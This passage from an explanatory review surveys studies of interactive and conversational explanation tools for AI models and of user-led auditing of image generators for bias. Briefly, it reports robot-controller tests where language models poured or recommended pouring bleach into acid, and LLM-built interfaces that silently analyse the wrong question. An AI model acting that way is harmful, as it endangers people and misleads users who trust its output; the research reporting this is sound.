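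The interactive version did not make people more accurate than the static one in any task, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. Seeing the model's predictions improved accuracy on the biographies with either version. On familiar cases, every group did worse than the model alone. On young defendants, people roughly matched the model, largely because the model was much less accurate on them than on familiar cases.

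Interaction didn't reduce over-reliance either. People generally agreed with more of the model's wrong predictions when they could see them, whichever display they had. In the pretrial task, the group that had the interactive display throughout agreed with the most wrong predictions, though not significantly more than the group with the static display.

In the pretrial task, people agreed with fewer wrong predictions about young defendants, the unfamiliar cases, than about older ones. The same was true of the group that never saw the model's predictions. Those people can't have been rejecting its advice, so their own guesses must have matched its mistakes less often. The result therefore isn't clear evidence for Liu and colleagues' suggestion that people may be better at detecting a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. In the profession task, people who saw the predictions agreed with wrong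 ones about as often on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones.

The paper's interface showed no warning that the model was not trained on defendants under 25. A participant could drag the age slider down to 19 and get a prediction that looked as definite as any other.

In both tasks about defendants, people with the interactive version were nevertheless more likely to call the model's help useful. In the pretrial task, they also more often named age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less often named prior convictions, which were more closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, they more often named race and sex. Liu and colleagues worry that interaction may reinforce people's biases, though some participants may have been picking up a real pattern, since race was one of the three facts most closely related to reoffending in this dataset.

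A pilot study with 15 people suggests another reason the sliders helped so little. Some participants barely touched them, while others played with them for a long time. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

### Why someone can predict a model and miss its mistakes

The two results are compatible, because knowing what a model will do is different from knowing when it is wrong. Suppose a university uses a simple formula based on an applicant's grade average, out of 4, and maths test score, out of 170:

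points = 20 × grade average + (maths score − 130)

The university accepts anyone with at least 95 points. Priya, an invented applicant, has a grade average of 3.1 and a maths score of 160. She gets 62 + 30 = 92 points, and the model rejects her.

A user with sliders soon finds out what would change the model's decision. A grade average of 3.3 gives the applicant 96 points, and a maths score of 163 gives her exactly 95. The user learns that a tenth of a grade point counts as much as two points on the maths test. They can then predict that the model will reject an applicant with a grade average of 3.4 and a maths score of 155, who gets 93 points, so they would do well on the admissions quiz.

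But Priya's college grades harshly, and her 3.1 puts her near the top of her class. The model learned from applicants whose colleges grade more generously, so rejecting her is probably a mistake. Users can't discover this by moving the sliders, because the formula doesn't include her college, and they could learn the whole formula and still agree with the rejection. An admissions officer who knows the college might spot the mistake without changing any inputs.

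In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) make this argument formally. Let f(x) be the right answer for an input x, and g(x) the model's answer, so the model is wrong wherever the two differ. A probe gives the user only g(x). Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation derived only from g can help someone predict the model. But once the person has seen the model's answer, the explanation can't help them find the right answer or recognise an error unless they already know something about the task. In their example, an alien who understands no human language sorts articles by topic. The alien could learn that the model files articles containing "basketball" under sports, but couldn't tell when this was a mistake.

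Despite the proof, sliders can still help users find errors when the model's behaviour conflicts with what they already know. If the admissions officer raised Priya's maths score and her points fell, the officer would know that something was wrong. Errors are much harder to spot when a model predicts whether a particular defendant will reoffend, because lay people know little that would help them judge its answer. Some of what they think they know may also be wrong. In the pilot study, one participant thought a violent offence should make the model more likely to predict that a defendant would break the terms of release, but in the model it made that prediction less likely.

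*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both abilities in the same people. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw essentially the same predictions, but some could also see how the model calculated them. In the first experiment, participants who saw the workings of a model with only two features were best at predicting what price it would give.

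The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted a price that was far too high. People who could see how the model worked corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. For a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people made better estimates without a model.

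The extra numbers probably distracted people from the strange combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination. They moved further from the model's price, and seeing the model's workings no longer made a significant difference. Nobody in these experiments could change the inputs. With a slider and a reason to vary the number of bathrooms, someone might have noticed that a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment added as much to the price as a second one in a family home, and they would have known from common sense that this was wrong.

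Later studies also suggest that researchers should measure the two abilities separately. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested how well people understood a system that makes recommendations to groups, and their results differed between predicting its output, answering what-if questions and detecting errors. The what-if questions were hard and took nearly two minutes each, about three times as long as error detection. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right in only about 34% of the cases where an AI system was wrong, and seeing an explanation of its prediction didn't change this figure.

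### Crowd workers, simple models and short sessions

Paid online workers may care less about their answers than a judge or a doctor would. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports face-matching experiments in which performance fell steeply when the AI gave wrong advice. The paper notes that mistakes had no consequences for participants, which may have made them more willing to agree with the AI. This objection applies less to the admissions experiment than to the one on defendants, because Cheng and colleagues paid participants $2 for taking part and up to $3 more for correct answers, which gave them some reason to try.

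Lay people also know much less about crime than judges do. An experienced judge might use the same sliders more effectively, with a firmer idea of how the prediction ought to change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to judges, though judges also find it hard to predict reoffending.

The admissions result would probably be weaker for many real systems, because the models tested were linear. In a linear model, ten more points on a test add the same amount to every applicant's score, so a user can learn a rule from one person and apply it to everyone. The census network would be harder to learn, because a larger capital gain raised its score in one range and lowered it in another. The poor results for spotting errors are more worrying because people struggled even with these simple models, where each feature had a fixed weight.

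The sessions were short as well. The whole admissions survey took about 20 minutes on average. In the tasks on defendants and biographies, people with an interactive display took a median of 12 minutes, compared with 7 for those without one. Someone who uses a model every day for a year might learn where it fails, but they would have to find out what happened after each decision, and a bank, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Even feedback may not be enough. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an experiment with a simplified treatment task, found that even physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

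The unfamiliar cases were also only mildly unusual. A 22-year-old defendant was unlike those in the model's training data but would seem ordinary to most people. Anyone could see that the apartment with three bathrooms was strange once someone pointed it out, so people may do better when an input unlike the training data also looks odd to them.

### Sliders for doctors and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave sliders to experts and lay people. Their models first identify features that a person can recognise in an image, such as a scaly patch of skin, and then use these to reach an answer. A user who thinks the model has identified a feature wrongly can move that feature's slider and see whether the answer changes.

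In the expert study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of skin conditions with help from a model that was right about 70% of them. Seven of the 12 used the sliders. The doctors agreed with the model's original answer in 66% of the cases where they used the sliders and 82% of the other cases. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped doctors avoid trusting the model too much. But the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and may have done so because they already doubted the answer. Those who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time, which is no real difference in such a small group.

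The lay study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with move suggestions from a model. For half the groups, the researchers had trained the model on cards with differently designed aces and sevens. On the ordinary designs, its accuracy fell to 81%, compared with 99% for a model trained on ordinary cards. This is a cleaner test of out-of-distribution inputs than the one with young defendants, because a player can recognize a seven even if the model misclassifies it.

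Players noticed which features the model had misread. As the games went on, they kept correcting those features but made fewer changes to the ones the model got right. In one pair of groups with the weakened model, people who used the sliders chose the best move 84% of the time, compared with 76% for people who had sliders but left them alone. With the accurate model, the corresponding figures were 84% and 87%. This pattern fits the idea that sliders help people who can recognise the error for themselves. The evidence is weak, because only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them and the overall effect on accuracy was not statistically significant. Using the sliders also made players agree with the model more often, which can be harmful when the model is wrong.

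Wrong predictions mislead professionals as well as crowd workers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians and found that inaccurate predictions made their treatment decisions less accurate. Hiding the wrong predictions reduced the harm overall but led to more false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition the patient has. The researchers could hide every wrong prediction because they knew which ones were wrong, but a hospital could not do this with real patients.

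Doctors may benefit more from a tool that points out what is unusual about a patient. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors to think aloud while deciding how to treat complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One display let them choose a treatment plan and see the patient's predicted risk of needing a further drug. Other displays gave different information, including a list of unusual features of the case. Different kinds of information affected the doctors' reasoning in different ways, such as by helping them resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. The doctors found information most valuable when it added to what they already knew and fitted the decision they were making.

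## Dashboards compared with conversational explanation

An explanation dashboard combines sliders with charts and counterfactuals, and the user decides which to open. A conversational tool has a text box or a guided chat instead, so a nurse can ask about a diabetes model without knowing which chart shows the answer. In one comparison, people found facts about a model faster and more accurately by asking than by using a dashboard. No experiment so far has shown that chat helps people notice a model's mistakes, and one suggests that it makes them worse at this.

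### What a full dashboard contains

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built a fairly typical dashboard for a model that judges loan applications (XAI stands for explainable AI). It offers:

- a partial dependence plot (an averaged sweep)
- a chart of how much each feature counted for or against this applicant
- a counterfactual, here the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
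- an editor based on Google's What-If Tool
- a decision path, which is a series of steps leading to the prediction

The chart of features uses a method called SHAP, which divides the difference between one applicant's score and the average score among the features. For a model that only adds up contributions, like the loan formula, a feature's share is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average value, with the subtraction done first. Suppose the bank's average applicant has an S of 1.20. Dana's is 0.23, so the shares in her chart add up to −0.97.

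| Feature | Dana | Average | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 42 | 50 | 0.04 × (42 − 50) = −0.32 |
| Debt (thousands) | 18 | 12 | −0.05 × (18 − 12) = −0.30 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 0.08 × (2 − 5) = −0.24 |
| Age | 29 | 40 | 0.01 × (29 − 40) = −0.11 |

The chart only compares Dana with the average applicant, though a user might take it to mean that she should work on her income first. She would get the loan by either paying off $4,000 of debt or earning about $4,400 more, and the chart doesn't show which is easier.

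Dashboards also show how important each feature is across all applicants, which is easy to confuse with its importance for one person. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared a dashboard and a chat tool for a heart-disease model, with only five participants. When the researchers asked about one patient on the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients, although two of them pointed out the ambiguity. With the chat tool, one participant who was asked to describe the model described the language model that ran the chat instead of the one that predicted heart disease.

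### How a typed question becomes an operation

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, introduced a chat tool that works with any classifier on a table of data. Suppose a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if they all had a body mass index (BMI) 10 points higher. TalkToModel handles the question in three steps:

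1. A language model translates it into commands from a fixed list: keep only the patients over 30, add 10 to their BMI, and get the predictions.
2. The program runs those commands on the data and the diabetes model.
3. It puts the results into a prewritten sentence. In the paper's example, the share of these patients with a prediction of diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

Other commands find counterfactuals, rank features, or reuse the group from the previous question so that the user can ask about "these people". One command searches for patterns in the model's errors. In the same example, it finds a group of 53 patients for whom the model is wrong 62% of the time, which nobody could learn by editing one patient's data. It also finds a group for whom the model is always wrong, but that group has only two people.

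The language model doesn't write the answer, so it can't make up a number, but it can mistranslate the question. Slack and colleagues tested it on questions that online workers had reworded. The best version produced exactly the right commands for 77% of the questions about diabetes, 66% of those about reoffending and 64% of those about credit. For combinations of commands that were not in its training examples, it was right on between 24% and 51% of questions.

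When a conversational system translates a question into the wrong command, the answer can easily look sensible. TalkToModel restricts its language model to grammatically valid commands, which avoids crashes but doesn't guarantee that the commands match the question. Its replies restate what the program did, so a careful reader can catch some mistakes, such as a reply about patients over 20 when the question was about patients over 30.

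### Looking up facts about a diabetes model

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular free dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. After a tutorial on each tool, each person answered five multiple-choice questions with one and five similar questions with the other. Participants could say that they couldn't work out the answer.

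| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

Multiplying the figures for each group gives the share of all questions that people answered correctly. Healthcare workers got 49% right with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel, and the professionals got 46% and 94%. People were also faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 with the dashboard.

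About 82% of the healthcare workers found the chat easier, 78% felt more confident in their answers with it, and 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future. Among the professionals, 85% also found it easier, but only 54% said they would be more likely to use it. One said they would rather look at the data themselves than get an answer within seconds.

Two questions about the most important features for a single patient accounted for nearly half of the mistakes on the dashboard. To answer them, users had to open the right tab, choose the explanation for one patient instead of the whole dataset, and then rank the features. A better-designed dashboard could narrow the accuracy gap with conversational explanation.

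These large differences show that chat is a good way to look up facts about a model. But either tool could answer all the questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. Nobody had to decide whether the model's prediction for that patient was right. The admissions quiz had the same limitation.

### Ten loan decisions with an AI that is sometimes wrong

He and colleagues gave people a model that made mistakes and measured whether they followed it. They analysed results from 306 online participants in five groups of 61 or 62. Everyone saw the AI's predictions, but the explanations differed:

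- No explanation.
- The dashboard.
- A menu chat, which offered the same explanations through buttons and drop-down lists.
- A steered chat, which also directed users to the features on which they had based their own first decision.
- A language-model chat, in which users could type anything and GPT-4 chose the explanation and put it into words.

Each participant judged ten loan applications with 11 features, such as income and credit history. They first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy and named the three features that mattered most to them. Then they saw the AI's prediction, with an explanation if their group received one, and decided again. He and colleagues chose the applications so that the AI was right about seven of them. The AI was highly confident in two of its three mistakes. In a pilot study, people without any AI got about 60% right.

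Asking people for two decisions lets researchers separate useful reliance from over-reliance. People should switch if they are wrong at first and the AI is right, but keep their answer if they are right and the AI is wrong.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chat | Steered chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
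| Switched when wrong and the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Every group with an explanation abandoned correct answers significantly more often than the group without one, and the language-model group did so significantly more often than the dashboard group. The menu-chat group did not differ significantly from the dashboard group on this measure. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

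The averages in the table reveal why accuracy stayed so flat. Let a be the number of right predictions that a person accepts, out of seven, and b the number of wrong ones they reject, out of three:

correct answers = a + b

answers that match the AI's = a + (3 − b)

On average, people without explanations agreed with the AI 7.4 times and made 6.2 correct decisions, accepting 5.3 of its right predictions and rejecting 0.9 of its wrong ones. People who could chat with a language model agreed with the AI 8.9 times and made 6.3 correct decisions, accepting 6.1 right predictions and rejecting 0.2 wrong ones. The chat group accepted 0.8 more right predictions but rejected 0.7 fewer wrong ones, so the two groups made nearly the same number of correct decisions.

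Over-reliance did little to lower people's accuracy in this experiment. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 70%, better than any group's average. Over-reliance would lower accuracy more if the model were worse. If the AI were right only half the time, close to the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' models for young defendants, and people accepted and rejected its predictions at the same rates as before, the group without explanations would get about 53% right and the language-model group about 47%.

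In the study by He and colleagues, participants rated how well they understood the system and its features, and the researchers checked how closely the three features each person considered most important matched the model's SHAP ranking. The self-ratings did not differ significantly between the dashboard, menu chat and steered chat groups. On the objective measure, the language-model group did significantly worse than each of those three groups.

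They measured trust with a questionnaire. People with the dashboard, menu chat or steered chat found the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but the three interfaces did not differ significantly. The paper's abstract is more favorable to chat than these tests are, reporting better understanding and higher trust with the conversational interface than with the dashboard.

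The language-model group used the what-if editor, the counterfactuals and the SHAP charts significantly more than the groups with the other two chats, but still followed more wrong predictions than any other group. Some of them also asked the chat whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. That is a natural question for someone who seems to know the case, but it invites the chat to give its own opinion when its role is to explain the model's prediction.

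The result for the language-model chat is weaker evidence than the rest. He and colleagues added that group later, outside their preregistered plan, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other four groups. The people who joined later may have differed from the earlier participants. The measure of keeping a right answer also depends on at most three applications per person. Still, a fall from 29% to 11% is large, and the finding that every kind of explanation increased over-reliance comes from the original, randomised groups.

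### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used the phrase "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. In their studies, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as a zip, after trying to explain step by step how each one worked.

Having an explanation may lead users to overestimate how well they understand a model. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) think this bias probably caused the over-reliance they found, and suggest that a fluent language model strengthens it.

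The researchers inferred an illusion of understanding but did not measure it. They could have asked participants to rate their understanding, then had them explain the model or predict its answers, and checked whether the ratings fell. The language-model group scored poorly on the model's important features, which is consistent with an illusion, but an illusion also requires people to overestimate their understanding. The paper's main test of self-rated understanding did not include that group.

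An illusion of understanding does not explain some of the paper's figures well. People who rated their understanding of the features higher were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong (a correlation of −0.29), but so were people who scored higher on the objective measure (−0.30). If false confidence were the whole problem, real knowledge should have helped. Some people may simply defer to the AI. They would accept its wrong answers, and they could also score well on the objective measure by copying the features at the top of the chart.

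The best design for such a tool depends on why users defer to the model. A short quiz might correct users who overestimate their understanding of it. The quiz wouldn't help much if users defer because they know little about lending, and they would instead need to know when the model tends to be wrong.

### Finding a model's systematic errors

Kruschel and colleagues tested whether chat helps people find out where a model fails. Their 42 participants, all with work experience in jobs that involve decisions, predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model. The researchers had deliberately weakened the model by training it on less data, and it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds.

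All participants had the same dashboard, with a curve for each feature's contribution. Half could also question a language-model assistant, while the other half could read written questions and answers. They practised on 16 cases, seeing the true number of rentals after each, and then made predictions for new cases without feedback or assistance. Finally, they answered questions about how the model worked and where in each feature's range it was badly wrong.

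| | Chat | Written answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where it is wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% by guessing |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change this, but 42 participants are too few to be sure. Based on the published test statistic, the true effect of chat on finding errors could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points worse to 13 points better. Participants also made little use of the help they had.

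Unlike the loan participants, both groups predicted better than the model did. They had several advantages: the researchers had told them that the model was imperfect, half the practice cases were ones it got badly wrong, and they saw the right answer each time. Most people also know that strong winds discourage people from cycling. The experiment had no group without the dashboard or without feedback, so it can't show which of these helped. After correcting for lucky guesses, participants still found fewer than a third of the model's weak spots on average, so they may have relied more on common sense about cycling than on knowledge of the model.

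A second experiment from 2026 seems at first to confirm the results on over-reliance. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 57 people with some experience of AI audited alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. Each person reviewed 20 alerts, six of them wrong, with no explanation, a dashboard or a language-model chat. The paper reports that when the system was wrong, chat users kept a right answer only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for dashboard users and 57% for people without explanations.

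Those are the same percentages that He and colleagues reported for loans. For all four measures of reliance, the averages, standard deviations and test statistics are identical to two decimal places. For accuracy, the standard deviations and test statistic match, and only the averages for the dashboard and the chat differ. Two experiments with different tasks, 57 people in one and 306 in the other, would not produce this by chance, and the drone paper doesn't explain it. The figures can't count as independent confirmation unless the researchers can account for the match.

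### Why experience and tutorials are not enough

People who build models for a living also misread these tools, so training may not be enough. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 people with machine-learning experience at a large technology company examine a model of American census data. The researchers had prepared six common problems for them to find. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

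Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave them credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One who saw the jump wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

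Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all the groups, about two thirds thought it was ready to deploy. Everyone had access to a tutorial, yet few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

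More experienced participants were somewhat less likely to accept the nonsensical charts, so training may help. Participants also read the charts more accurately when the model itself added up separate contributions than when the charts showed SHAP explanations of a more complicated model.

The survey used static charts. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested whether people think harder when they can change the inputs, using a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. One group analysed a model with ordinary code, two had static explanations, and two had interactive tools, one of which was the What-If Tool. People with static explanations spent a fifth as much time on the task as those with ordinary code and were 17% less accurate. The interactive tools took more effort and were harder to use, but they didn't solve the problem, and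 neither did earlier experience with machine learning or with such tools.

The researchers' explanation is that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. A tool that supplies a plausible answer early gives them a reason to stop sooner. Users tended to answer more accurately when they were less confident and more sceptical, so a pleasant, reassuring tool does not necessarily serve them best.

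Chat could in principle correct a user's misreading of an explanation as it happens. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) presents a system meant to do this by guiding users to recognise conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. It also notes that earlier work on conversational tools paid little attention to whether users misunderstood the explanations.

### When a language model builds the interface

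A language model can also write a new what-if tool on request. A sales manager might ask how much more advertising it would take to reach a target, and get a page with sliders and a chart made for that question. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such a page does what the user asked.

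They wrote or generated 405 what-if questions about five business datasets. For each question, two people recorded what a correct answer would need: the subset of the data, the outcome, the change to the inputs, any constraints, the objective and the type of analysis. Three language models then each wrote complete interfaces for 150 of the questions.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
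| No working interface | 20.7% | 44.7% | 17.3% |

Errors in working pages were a more serious problem than broken pages, because users can see when a page is broken. Depending on the language model, between 35.5% and 81.9% of working pages got at least one part of the question wrong. The worst model misrepresented the objective in 77.5% of the cases that had one, and the highest error rate for constraints was 58.2%. Gathani and colleagues scored the pages with an automated judge, which agreed with human scoring on 90% of a sample of 40.

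One question was how far two kinds of advertising would have to increase for sales to pass $950,000 in weeks when a third kind was below a certain level. GPT-5 produced a complete page with sliders, summary cards and a heatmap. The page showed the target as out of reach, with highest predicted sales of $933,027. But the code had trained the model on all weeks instead of only those in the question, and it had searched a grid of increases that barely changed the prediction. Another interface, which restricted the data correctly, found a combination with predicted sales of $1,253,612.

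The manager could not have discovered this from the page, because the sliders worked correctly on an analysis the manager had never asked for. Each move of a slider would have given a new number consistent with the wrong conclusion. With the census model, a ten-point sweep could miss a dip in the model's behaviour, but the user was at least testing the right model.

A small misreading can be just as hard to notice. Suppose Dana asks such a tool what would happen if she cut her debt by $4,000. Her score should be 0.61, but if the tool sets her debt to $4,000 instead, the score is 0.72. Both scores are above the threshold, so Dana would get a correct "yes" but overestimate how safely she had passed. Gathani and colleagues found this confusion between changing a value by an amount and changing it to that amount. They also found missing subsets and a ranking that showed the least important features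 instead of the most important.

One proposed remedy is to have the language model first write a short specification, with separate entries for the subset, the objective and so on. An ordinary program then turns the specification into an interface in the same way each time. This makes mistakes easier to locate but doesn't reduce how many the model makes at first. Across 1,215 specifications from three language models, 52% were right at the first attempt. Of the 578 wrong ones, 520 would still have produced a working page.

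When people identified the type of error and the language model then corrected it, the share of correct specifications rose to 80%, though some corrections introduced new faults elsewhere. The language models were poor at finding errors themselves. They agreed with human judges 64% of the time on whether a specification contained any mistake, and they raised too many false alarms. Gathani and colleagues have not yet tested whether ordinary users can spot errors in a specification, and a sales manager may find it little easier to check than code.

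The newest language models in these tests came out in 2025, so current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. But some of the mistakes arise because the questions are ambiguous. The two people who recorded the correct answers initially disagreed about 44% of the answers. One question was how the probability of losing customers varies between those with one product and those with three. This could mean comparing two groups of existing customers, or changing each customer's number of products. The two analyses can give different answers, so even a perfect programmer would have to ask the user which one they wanted.

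## Testing image generators and language models by prompt

A sweep can run through any of the loan model's four inputs, but an image generator has a text box that accepts any sentence. A user can change "a photo of a doctor" to "a photo of a nurse", but nobody can list all the other words the user might have tried or arrange them along a slider.

The output is also harder to judge. The bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but there is no single correct picture of a doctor. One image of a male doctor is fine, but many people would call it a fault if the model drew a man almost every time, and they would have to look at many images to notice.

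The same prompt can produce a good result one time and a bad one the next, because both kinds of model usually rely on randomness. A language model usually writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Most image generators start from random noise.

### How many runs it takes to see a fault

Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a certain prompt contain an insult. Someone who runs the prompt once has a 5% chance of seeing the fault. If the runs are independent, the chance of missing it n times in a row is 0.95^n, so:

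chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − 0.95^n

| Runs | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 32 | 81% |
| 59 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing an insult that appears in 5% of answers, a user must run the prompt at least log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4 times, which means 59 runs. A fault in 1% of answers would take 299 runs. The user also has to read every answer and notice the insult, and all of these runs test only one prompt.

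Professional tests can also fall short of these numbers. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models as robot controllers, in settings that ranged from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. Each model tried each task ten times per setting, and those ten runs differed only in the model's random choices. In one task, a person asks the robot to pour leftovers into a waste beaker, but one leftover is bleach and the beaker holds acid. The models poured the bleach, or said the robot should, in 15 of 360 runs (about 4%). At that rate, a set of ten runs would contain no mistakes 65% of the time.

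### WeAudit: comparing two prompts

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website where ordinary users look for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. Unlike IndieLabel's users, who search existing comments, they write their own inputs. In early trials with 11 people, participants often sensed that something was wrong but struggled to explain it. One compared "rich people" with "poor people", saw that all the poor people were dressed in the same style, and couldn't say why that was a problem. The finished site supports six activities, which users can repeat:

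1. Explore: type one prompt, or two to compare. Users who are stuck can open examples from earlier expert audits, such as a politician and a politician's secretary giving a speech.
2. Inspect: look at the two sets of images side by side, or go back to earlier prompts in a sidebar.
3. Reflect: think about prompts that might produce images harmful to oneself or to people one cares about.
4. Report: fill in a form that asks what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and how the images would look if the problem were fixed.
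5. Discuss: comment on other people's reports in a forum.
6. Verify: judge whether someone else's report is clear and whether its reasoning makes sense.

Deng and colleagues tested the site with 45 students at an American university, in fields from computer science to public policy. The study lasted three weeks, but the students spent only 40 minutes of the opening session testing prompts. After that, using the forum was optional. The students submitted 164 reports, and 17 students posted 62 comments.

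The students spent 83% of their testing time on the page with two prompts, and 74% of the reports compared prompts. A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to images for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Another report compared "white american house" with "african american house". A student who commented on it said the model drew huge houses for the first prompt and small, dark ones for the second.

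The study had no group without the comparison page, so it can't show how many of these problems the students would have missed otherwise, or how many of the reported differences were due to chance. One student's comment mentions six images for a prompt. Suppose half of all the model's images of professors and half of all its images of teaching assistants show a woman. With six images of each, the numbers of women will still differ by two or more 39% of the time, and by three or more 15% of the time. Someone who tries five pairs of prompts could easily find an apparent bias that disappears when the prompts are run again.

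Running both prompts again would be an easy check, but the site's verification step doesn't include it, because verifiers judge only the report and its images. Many of the reported differences are probably still real, since earlier expert audits found that small changes in wording can shift the gender and race of the people in generated images.

### Which topics the students tested

The students attached 205 tags to their reports to name the groups affected. Race accounted for 76 and gender for 65, together 69% of the tags. No report combined education with disability, or age with income level. The students had mostly examined racial and gender bias, but a developer who saw 164 reports might think they had covered the model's social biases thoroughly.

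The examples from expert audits may have contributed to this. Students who opened more of them submitted more reports for each prompt they tried (correlation 0.77), but many of those reports were close variations on the examples. One student compared professional and unprofessional headshots right after viewing an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles.

To counteract this, the site showed which groups and harms other users had reported least. Twelve of the 45 students said that seeing other people's topics nudged them towards neglected ones, and one of them decided to look for harms to disabled people because the site listed the topic as underexplored. Overall, the reports still focused heavily on race and gender.

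### Which reports developers could use

Deng and colleagues then showed the reports to ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI. Several found the answers about why an image was harmful, and to whom, especially helpful. One said their team would give more weight to reports that writers had marked as relevant to their own identities.

Practitioners also valued the forum. Some would use expressions of surprise to decide what to fix first, since the public might react the same way. Deng and colleagues object that this may protect the company's reputation more than the people affected. Disagreement was also useful because it could cast doubt on a report. When one student reported a comparison of an angry person with angry women, another replied that the men and women had very similar facial expressions, which is a reason to doubt that the model was at fault.

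Dozens of reports were hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the form didn't ask how anyone would use the images. For example, pictures in which every engineer is a man could do harm in a careers brochure but might suit a film that takes place in 1920. Some practitioners also wanted a rating of how serious each problem was.

Asking other people to verify the reports helped but had limits. Deng and colleagues recruited 84 online workers, and on average about 80% of those who checked a report could understand why its writer saw harm. In a few cases, most of the workers couldn't understand a harm that every researcher on the team could. The researchers suggest that the people who wrote these reports may have belonged to groups with few members among the workers. A company that discarded every report without majority support could lose some of the most valuable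 ones.

All ten practitioners said the reports would help them take action, but none of them had to fix anything. The reports were also about Stable Diffusion, not the practitioners' own products, so the study doesn't show how many reports would have led to a change.

### More images and more models

Newer tools give users more images to compare. In *Seeing Twice*, Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested MIRAGE, a site that sends one prompt to up to four image generators and shows eight images from each. The 15 participants were aged 18 to 76, and several had little or no experience with AI. They saw images from one model first, then from all four.

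One participant asked for images of an intern working in Pittsburgh. In the first eight images, they noticed only that all the workers were outdoors. After seeing the rest, they noticed that workers with darker skin wore construction clothes, while those with lighter skin wore office clothes and carried keyboards and notebooks.

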